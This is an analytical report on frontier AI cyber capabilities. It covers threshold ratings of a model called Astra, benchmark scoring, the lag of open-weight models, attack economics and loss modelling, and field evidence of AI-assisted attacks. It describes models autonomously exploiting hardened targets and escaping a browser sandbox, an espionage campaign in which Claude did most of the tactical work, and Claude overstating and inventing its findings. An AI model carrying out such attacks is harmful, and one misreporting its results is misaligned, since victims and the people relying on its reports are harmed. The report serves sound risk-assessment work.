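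OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its Critical level for capabilities that could create a new kind of threat of severe harm. By severe harm, OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is Critical for cyber if it meets either of these conditions:

- With suitable tools and nobody guiding it, it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them.
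- It can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level, because a Critical model could harm OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets "indicative thresholds" for them, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, receives the results and can either decide whether the model has reached that level or ask experts to investigate further. The company's top leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

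On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company now believed Astra met the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, with restrictions on its most advanced cyber functions.

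"Cannot rule out" is a much weaker claim than "has reached". Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model meets the definition can't rule it out, but would probably be wrong to declare that it does. Whether a developer can rule out a threshold also depends on the quality of its tests. If the best models all get full marks, the developer may become unable to rule out that its model has reached the threshold, even if the model is far below it.

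Acting on the weaker claim is still sensible, since waiting for proof could leave a dangerous model without safeguards. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that Anthropic did this with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, applying safeguards against weapons development even though it had not found that the model passed the threshold requiring them. But the two claims give different dates for a timeline. For Astra the dates were 25 days apart, but a model could stay at "cannot rule out" indefinitely.

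### The test results

OpenAI and Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. The scores come from OpenAI's launch page and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and from Irregular.

| Test | Task | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in a browser component | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt | The same for 20 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% |
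| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known vulnerabilities in varied software | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how privately written programs operate, without their source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 targets, nearly all through zero-days | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Meet 226 attack objectives on real software and hardware | 38% | 15% |

Sol's 5.5% is too low, because a limit on the number of steps cut its attempts short. With fewer such limits it scored 11.5%.

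While working on the rebuilt ExploitBench, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. OpenAI then had Astra attack two hardened targets, a widely used browser and the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI's security experts supervised the runs for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. Astra had the targets' source code and could run up to 64 subagents (helper agents that work on parts of a task).

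Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours. These two results match OpenAI's definition better than any score in the table, because the targets were real and hardened, the vulnerabilities were new, and nobody directed the attack.

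### What the 61-point gap says about memory

OpenAI suspected that Astra's full score on ExploitBench was inflated because its training data included material about old vulnerabilities. In OpenAI's example, Astra failed to exploit a task's intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. ExploitBench gives full credit for running the attacker's code on the target, whichever flaw makes it possible. ExploitGym is stricter because a judge checks that the model used the intended flaw.

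The rebuilt version contains only vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ends. The 61-point drop from 100% to 39% isn't a reliable measure of how much of the original score came from memory, because OpenAI seems to have scored the two versions differently. On the original, Astra had five attempts at each vulnerability, one complete success earned full credit, and partial progress also counted. For the rebuilt version, OpenAI describes the result as a rate of complete success. This is probably an average over repeated attempts rather than a count of vulnerabilities solved, since 39% of 20 vulnerabilities is 7.8.

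The scoring rule alone could account for much of the gap. If Astra had the same 39% chance on every attempt at every vulnerability, its chance of at least one success in five would be

1 − (1 − 0.39)⁵ ≈ 92%

At the other extreme, the model might always succeed on about eight of the vulnerabilities and never on the rest, so extra attempts would add nothing. If only full successes count, the original rule would therefore give a score between 39% and 92%, and credit for partial progress could raise it. OpenAI also warns that some of the new vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's conditions, so even a perfect model might score below 100%.

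The gap therefore doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised. Scoring both versions by the same rule would give a better estimate, though the new vulnerabilities could still be harder than the old ones. The comparison with Sol is more informative because both models were tested on the same new items. Astra scored more than three times Sol's corrected 11.5%, and memorised answers can't explain that lead or the zero-days, which nobody had published.

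### Irregular's results

Irregular gave the two models objectives to achieve on current products, in which it had planted no flaws. From Sol to Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, the top tier.

The tier names are somewhat misleading. Irregular assigned them by predicting how difficult each challenge would be, but its predictions don't match the results well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The jump from 14% to 63% is a large improvement on one group of real targets, but the tier's label doesn't show that those targets were easy for an AI model.

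The Elite result is weak evidence of a limit because there were so few challenges. A model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail seven in a row about 6% of the time. But Irregular also reports that Astra had no success against any fully hardened target. Its exploit for a common browser worked with the browser's sandbox turned off. The sandbox is a barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer, and under normal settings an attacker would need a second exploit to get past it.

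This seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser test, in which Astra escaped the sandbox. The two teams may have used different browsers, and OpenAI's long runs with many subagents may have given the model a better chance of escaping. The teams may also mean different things by "hardened", since neither defines it precisely enough for an outsider to apply.

### Words without numbers

Whether Astra meets the zero-day condition for Critical depends on how many systems count as "many". OpenAI's experts describe success on two hardened targets. Irregular also reports zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but not in fully hardened configurations. Someone who took "many" to mean dozens could have kept Astra at High on the same evidence.

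OpenAI's reading seems to me a reasonable basis for safeguards, because exploits for one popular browser and one popular operating system could threaten more people than exploits for fifty obscure products. AISI also said in December that its Zero Energy results supported the rating. Still, two careful developers could have rated the same model differently, or reached the same rating months apart.

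"Material uplift" is also unclear, because Amazon's definition doesn't settle whether an 18-point gain among novices on an easy attack chain would count. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" leave developers to decide how much uplift is acceptable, and it would like the industry to agree on a meaning. Meta words one of its thresholds more concretely, as the automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practice, for example by installing all updates and requiring a second login step. But Meta doesn't specify how often the model must succeed.

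OpenAI could also have published more numbers for cyber. Its system card gives indicative thresholds for biology tests, such as 54% on questions about laboratory procedures, a score that only the top fifth of experts reach, but it gives none for cyber. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym and was rated Critical, while Sol scored 30.3% and was rated High. The card doesn't show where between those scores the threshold for Critical was, or whether ExploitGym affected the decision at all.

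Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" intended to warn it before a model reaches a dangerous level. If a model crosses a threshold but the company judges that it is still far from that level and that the risk is acceptable, the company may move the threshold. This is a sensible way to correct a threshold that was too sensitive, but it also lets the company change its own warning system. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

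### The case for judgement

Developers have good reasons not to tie decisions to a fixed score, as Astra shows. Rating any model with 100% on ExploitBench as Critical would have meant relying on a score that OpenAI thinks is inflated, while requiring 50% on the rebuilt version would have kept a model that could break into a hardened browser below Critical. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability, since attackers may later find better ways to use the model. It therefore bases its decisions on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable each test is.

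The Frontier Model Forum also recommends combining several kinds of evidence, though it acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. Anthropic argues that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. It wants developers to make a strong argument for safety instead, using the best evidence available at the time.

Developers write the thresholds, choose the tests and judge the results themselves, often while preparing to sell the model. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. No developer scored as high as 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. These scores are for written commitments, so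 a careful company with a vague document would do badly. Several developers have since revised their frameworks, but an outside review of one such revision, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that it still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical delayed parts of the model's development and release, which went against the company's short-term commercial interest. That makes the decision more credible, although a Critical rating is also an advertisement for a model's power. Decisions that a model is below a threshold deserve more suspicion, because they let a company go ahead as planned.

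A developer could keep the benefits of expert judgement by using it only to add safeguards. It would publish a score that triggers safeguards automatically, and its experts could still require them for a model that scored lower. This would cause some false alarms, because scores on old vulnerabilities can be inflated, so the developer would need to keep replacing its test items. Anthropic instead argues that third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's case is good enough, acknowledging that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

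## What has to happen between a test result and more harm?

A model does no harm by taking over a simulated network. For that result to lead to real harm, an attacker has to get that model or an equally capable one, be able to pay to run it, and want to use it. The attack then has to work on a real system, which somebody may be defending, and do damage. Each step can take months and some may never happen, so a test result can come long before any harm.

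Researchers have measured the delay before attackers gain access better than any other part of this chain. One team has tried to quantify the whole chain, from test scores to yearly losses.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The developer of a closed model can monitor customers, ban some and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) permanently gives up these controls, because anyone can keep a copy and run it privately. Once an open-weight model reaches a given level of ability, attackers can use that ability no matter what the developers of closed models do.

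Evaluators therefore track how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. They give both kinds of model the same tests, find the earliest closed model that did as well as the best open one, and count the months between the two release dates. In July 2026, AISI published such a comparison for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. GLM-5.2 matched the four-month-older Claude Opus 4.6 on isolated challenges and Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on cyber ranges. From these results, AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

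Other groups got similar figures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found the same model's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Lyptus compared time horizons and put the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. The research group Epoch AI combines several cyber benchmarks into one index, on which Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

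| Estimate | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Several | Internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Isolated challenges | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Not given | Time horizons | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

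How much weaker the open models are depends on both their lag in months and how fast time horizons double. Lyptus found a lag of 5.7 months, equal to its recent doubling time, so the best open model in its study could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one could. If the lag stayed the same but time horizons began to double twice as fast, the closed models' lead would grow from twofold to fourfold.

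### Why the lag depends on the test

GLM-5.3 would have no lag behind leading closed models on some tests. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on ExploitBench, which requires a model to build exploits. An index that averages such results can give a lag of 6 to 7 months even though no single test shows exactly that lag.

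Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a more extreme case. The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is running the attacker's own code on the target. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reports that Kimi K3 never achieved this in 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. A score of zero can't show exactly how far behind Kimi K3 is, because it matches any older closed model that also scored zero. It shows only that Kimi K3 is behind the first closed model to succeed.

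The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, could explain the uneven results. Closed models such as Claude block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about advanced attacks. If so, safeguards on closed models also slow down open ones, at least in the most dangerous skills. The explanation is plausible, but a test score can't show how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

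Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post about general ability, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The post adds that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because outside companies sometimes run open models badly. AISI's cyber ranges are probably less prone to overstating open models' ability than a well-known public benchmark is, since developers have less opportunity to train for them.

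It is unclear whether open models lag more in cyber than in general. CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports the opposite pattern, an average lag since January 2026 of four months in general and 6 to 7 months for cyber. In December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated a general lag of 93 days for Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. These estimates cover different models and months, so timing may explain much of the disagreement.

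Companies release leading models only every month or two, so the measured lag between closed and open models depends on which closed release is treated as the match. Suppose an open model scores 50% in June, and the best closed models scored 45% in January and 52% in March. The lag is three months if one counts from the first closed model to pass 50%, and five if 45% counts as close enough. So a difference of a month or two between published lags means little.

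### Whether the gap has held since the spring

All the closed models that AISI matched with GLM-5.2 came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in April 2026. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would make the same jump as quickly.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new cyber ranges. The lag is four months to the October release and five to the publication of the weights, which is the date that matters for private use. AISI concludes that the lag has stayed broadly the same while openly available models have become more capable.

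The reported match between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 is based on few runs. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that, on the easier of two versions of a small company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On the harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These results can't establish which model is better, but they make a lag of a year or more unlikely.

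Neither model could take over the Zero Energy range, which both Astra models took over every time. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, an equally capable open-weight model would appear between January and April 2027. That agrees with an NCSC assessment, quoted by Martin, that open-weight models will likely gain the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

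### What safeguards and restricted release achieve

Evaluators usually turn off some of a closed model's safeguards for these comparisons, so the measured lag is a poor guide to when attackers gain access. Attackers whom those safeguards stop may first get the ability from the open model. The lag is irrelevant to the rest, because they had the ability as soon as the closed model was released.

Safeguards also have trouble distinguishing attackers from defenders, because both often need the same technical help. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. Refusals matter less for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can alter the model.

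A developer can also limit who gets a model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. But within weeks GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. One company's restrictions delay access only until another company releases an equally capable model with looser restrictions.

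Makers of open-weight models have tried milder measures. Axios reports that Z.ai limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in August, yet by mid-October Epoch AI ranked it as the top open-weight model. Moonshot cut hacking data before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). AISI's later results suggest that the model kept much of its hacking ability, although nobody has published a comparison with an uncut version.

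Access restrictions can't keep an ability from attackers permanently, but the measured lag suggests that they can delay its spread by several months, and the Zero Energy results show that closed models were still well ahead in December. How much that delay helps depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Uren (2026) argued in the online publication Lawfare in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over access to Mythos moot, which seems to me too strong given this evidence.

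### Cost and motive

Running a model costs too little to stop most attackers. Martin reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's ranges cost about $42. Open models are often cheaper for the same work. In AISI's tests on isolated challenges that both models always solved, each task cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In another pairing, it cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use advertised prices, and an attacker who wants to run a large model privately also needs expensive hardware.

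Harder work costs more. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal gang could easily afford that, but a teenager might not.

Cheap attacks don't give anyone a new reason to steal, but they change which victims are worth attacking. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many badly protected organisations have been safe because attacking them did not pay. A simple version of this argument is that an attacker goes ahead when

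chance of success × gain from success > cost of the attack

Suppose a successful attack on a small firm would yield $2,000 and has a 5% chance of success, for an expected gain of $100. The attack loses money on average if it takes $500 of a skilled person's time, but is profitable if an AI agent can do it for $40. A large company that would yield $1 million at a 1% chance of success has an expected gain of $10,000, so it is worth attacking at either cost. The fall in cost therefore exposes mostly small and neglected targets.

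Attackers have to pay for the model, but they also risk arrest. In this example, an expected penalty of just $61 would protect the small firm again. Murphy and Stone point out that investigators often identify attackers from human habits, such as how they build exploits or reuse malicious software. An AI agent's attack may contain fewer of these clues, in which case AI would also lower the expected penalty.

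### A risk model from scores to losses

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues tried to estimate how test scores translate into yearly losses. They built nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and method. The attackers ranged from amateurs (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5). For each scenario, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the success rate and the damage per successful attack, then multiplied these four factors to get the expected yearly loss.

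They made these estimates at three levels of AI:

- **Baseline:** attackers get negligible help from AI. A specialist reviewed the numbers for each scenario.
- **State of the art:** attackers have the best AI of about October 2025. That meant a model that could complete 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and 12.5% of those in BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities.
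- **Saturated:** attackers have AI that can reliably complete every task in both benchmarks.

Murray and colleagues relied on judgement because no formula converts a benchmark score into a number of criminals. They ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and chose five. They then asked experts to estimate each part of the scenario, assuming that attackers had AI that could complete a given task and all the easier ones. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. After discussing one another's reasons, they estimated everything again.

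One scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert per round. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and a human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

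A computer then drew thousands of random values from the ranges the experts had given and multiplied them. Each draw used a single expert's answers, so a pessimist's estimate of one factor was combined with the same pessimist's estimates of the others. The result is a spread of possible yearly losses.

### Volume uplift with numbers

Volume uplift is the ratio of all attempted attacks with AI to those without it. Suppose that 200 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year without AI, and that 320 groups each attempt 15 with it. These figures are invented. The volume uplift is

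(15 × 320) ÷ (10 × 200) = 4,800 ÷ 2,000 = 2.4

If the success rate also rises from 5% to 6%, and the average loss from $100,000 to $110,000, expected yearly losses grow about 3.2 times, from $10 million to about $31.7 million, even though the success rate rose by only a fifth.

To find which factor matters most, Murray and colleagues compare the logarithms of the increases. In this example, the larger number of groups accounts for 41% of the rise, extra attempts for 35%, the success rate for 16% and damage for 8%. In their actual results, no factor dominated across the scenarios. Attempts per attacker never contributed most, partly because the simulated experts expected that a shortage of infrastructure and a greater risk of detection would limit attackers.

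### Results by type of attacker

This table shows how AI of late 2025 changed expected yearly losses in the nine scenarios.

| Attacker | Scenario | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and invoice fraud | Up, the largest rise |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Up |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Up |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic to take it offline | Up |
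| OC3 | Ransomware against small companies | Up |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large companies | Down |
| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Up |
| OC4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Up |
| OC5 | Espionage | Down |

Phishing came first because AI could already gather information about victims and write personal messages. Phishing and data theft had the two largest increases in attack volume. AI did not improve the success rate of data theft, so more attacks explain much of the increase in losses from it. Outside phishing, the size of the uplift showed no clear relationship with the attackers' skill.

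For espionage, the estimates of the number of attacks, the success rate and the damage all fell. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time would mislead and hinder highly skilled teams. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause that may explain some or all of the fall.

They calculate the average of an uncertain quantity as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

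Suppose the baseline number of attacks is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 5 to 100, which gives an average of about 24. A simulated expert then estimates that with AI the number is most likely 12, with a much narrower range of 8 to 20 and an average of about 13. The expert thinks AI makes attacks more common, but the calculated volume uplift is 0.52 because the new range leaves out the extreme high values. Murray and colleagues saw simulated experts narrow their ranges this way, so their espionage result is only weak evidence that AI ever reduced espionage.

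### How far to trust the model

The simulated experts can be checked against real ones in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These errors compound when the factors are multiplied. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% too low, the expected loss would be less than 3% of the correct figure (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The human experts predicted much larger increases in total losses than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

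The human experts aren't a reliable standard either. One gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The exercise is useful because it makes people state their assumptions, so a critic can dispute a particular number instead of the general impression that AI is dangerous.

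The experts estimate the chance that each step of an attack succeeds given that the previous step did. Multiplying these conditional chances is correct even when the steps depend on each other, but the experts may overlook the condition when they estimate. Suppose half of all companies are weak at two steps and the other half are strong at both, and an attacker always beats the weak companies and never the strong ones. The attacker succeeds half the time, but an expert who forgets the condition and answers 50% for each step gets 25%.

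The four main factors depend on each other, which is harder to handle. If AI draws in many new attackers, they will probably be less skilled than the existing ones and choose smaller victims, which would lower the average success rate and the average damage. But higher success rates may attract more attackers. Experts who consider each factor separately can easily miss both effects.

Progress since October 2025 has affected the results most. In the large-infrastructure scenario, the simulated experts consistently reasoned that current AI could not yet meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra had built exploits for a hardened browser and operating system without human direction. The saturated level, at which Murray and colleagues found significantly higher losses, therefore probably describes today's best models better than the level they call state of the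 art. Even that level may be too low, because both benchmarks consist of separate tasks and don't test the long attacks that models can now complete.

The model also assumes that every attacker has full access to the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance of getting it. In a simple version, if a share s of attackers has access and AI multiplies the losses they cause by U, total losses are multiplied by

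1 + s × (U − 1)

With U = 3, losses rise by 20% when a tenth of attackers have access and by 180% when nine tenths do. A capable open-weight release could therefore raise losses sharply without any advance in the best models. Estimates of when harm will rise should depend on when such models are released as well as on the highest test scores.

### When defenders have the same models

Murray and colleagues leave out new defences because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. Others expect defenders to gain at least as much as attackers. A software company that finds a flaw before attackers do can fix it for all its customers. Google has already used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the affected version came out.

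Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which found that extra effort on both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. Attackers can use any flaw the defender has missed, so when both sides find only a few, most of the flaws attackers find are still usable. But a fixed system has a finite number of flaws, and a defender who searches hard enough can find nearly all of them.

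The table illustrates the effect with an invented system that has 100 flaws. It gives the number of flaws attackers can use when attackers and defenders each find the same share independently.

| Share found by each side | Every fix installed at once | No fixes installed | No fixes installed, and attackers learn from published fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 75 |
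| 90% | 9 | 90 | 99 |

An organisation that installs every fix immediately is in more danger for a while and then becomes safer, while one that installs none becomes steadily less safe as AI improves. In the last column, defenders' discoveries increase the danger to the organisation that installs no fixes, because a published fix reveals where the flaw was.

The Firefox results show that this last column is realistic. The exploits Lee describes came from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Even a careful user can't install a fix before it arrives, and an organisation that waits months to install it gives attackers far more time.

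The dispute over whether AI favours attack or defence is therefore partly about which organisations people have in mind. Optimists tend to describe large technology companies, which can use new methods quickly. Murphy and Stone describe "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software with few security staff. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Such firms usually spend more on security after an attack, so some of the improvement would come only after the damage.

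The table also simplifies in ways that favour defenders. Real systems gain new flaws whenever somebody adds code, and AI is making it easier to write a lot of it. However, the best argument for giving defenders early access is that two sides using similar models will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first.

Events in 2026 fit the first half of this process, in which both sides find more flaws. Public disclosures of vulnerabilities rose sharply after Mythos Preview appeared, which Epoch AI, in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), took as a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale. A wave of critical disclosures came in October, and some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote that the people responding were under strain, but that this looked like the system working. He expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take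 a long time to level off.

More disclosures give people the chance to fix more flaws, but they can also overwhelm those who have to install the fixes. A 4 to 7 month lead over open-weight models can help a company that needs a month to install an important update, but one that needs a year will still be exposed when those models catch up.

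## Do real attacks show the uplift that tests measure?

If AI helps attackers as much as the tests suggest, real attacks should show signs of it. AI developers, security agencies, researchers who read criminal forums, and companies that monitor internet traffic all collect evidence about this, and each group sees a different part of what attackers do.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
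|---|---|---|
| Developers' misuse reports | What attackers asked a model to do | Other companies' models, open-weight models and, often, what happened to the victim |
| Agencies' incident records | Which attacks did damage and how the attackers got in | Attacks that victims missed or kept quiet about and, often, whether AI was involved |
| Studies of criminal forums | What criminals buy, recommend and complain about | States, closed groups and people who keep good methods to themselves |
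| Exploitation data | How soon and how often attackers try to use a flaw | Whether an attempt worked, and whether a person or an AI agent made it |

None of these sources has a control group, so field evidence can at best show that attacks changed as AI improved.

### Anthropic's banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

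The 22.6-point rise is too large to be explained by luck. If the accounts were split about evenly between the two periods, the margin of error would be about 7 points. The larger uncertainty is over which accounts Anthropic caught and which it selected for the study. The 832 are only some of the accounts it banned, and the researchers chose ones with enough detail about what the users did.

Better detection alone could produce a rise this large. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers use a model throughout the year. In the first half, the developer catches 20% of each group, or 200 and 100 people, so a third of those caught are higher-risk. In the second half, it still catches 20% of the low-risk attackers but 50% of the higher-risk ones, or 200 and 250 people. The higher-risk share rises to 56%, although the attackers haven't changed.

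Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also point to an 8.9% rise in requests for help finding accounts inside a network and an 8.6% fall in requests for help with phishing. This shift suggests attackers were using AI at later stages of an attack, but better detection of people working inside networks could also cause it. The typical account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves of the year.

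The rise also depends on where the researchers drew the line between low and medium risk. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, raising the average by only about 6 points would lift the share above the line from 33.5% to 56.1%. A 6-point increase could still matter, but it sounds much less dramatic than a 1.7-fold increase in risky attackers.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) argues that AI now carries out advanced steps for less sophisticated people. Part of the evidence is that the least skilled users in the data employed about 16 techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. However, users who ask for help with a technique may not succeed at it, and Guru and colleagues state that their scores don't predict whether an attack will work. Most of the help also came before an attack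 began. Of the 832 accounts, 67.3% used AI to write malicious software, while 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network.

### A largely automated espionage campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known case of AI being used to attack real organisations. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

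People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours examining a target and preparing a way in, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

These figures describe how the attackers divided the work, so they don't directly measure uplift. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. This assumes that labour was the team's only limit and that Claude's work was as good as a person's. But Anthropic reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved.

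It is also unknown how many of the 30 targets the group would have broken into without AI. A well-resourced state team might have broken into a handful anyway. The group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available security tools, so the campaign is better evidence that AI can save labour than that it can give a state new abilities.

Outsiders have questioned the importance of the case. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, cite a rebuttal based on the high failure rate and on doubts that the efficiency gains made much difference. They also object more generally that AI companies and security vendors rarely release the data behind their reports, and that the security industry has an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. These are good reasons to be cautious about Anthropic's interpretation. But Anthropic published the failures itself,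 though it had little commercial reason to, and a high failure rate may not matter much to an attacker with many targets.

The campaign also shows how tests can understate what attackers can do. No model completed either of AISI's first two cyber ranges until April 2026, seven months after Anthropic detected these intrusions. On a range, an agent must compromise one particular network without help, while these attackers could correct the model's mistakes and needed to break into only one of 30 targets. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, the chance of breaking into at least one target would be about 96%.

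### What criminals tell each other

Hughes and colleagues studied people who use open cybercrime forums. They searched an archive of forum posts for AI-related words and found 97,895 discussion threads started between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025. They read 3,203 of these threads closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others. They later added a sample that runs to 10 July 2026.

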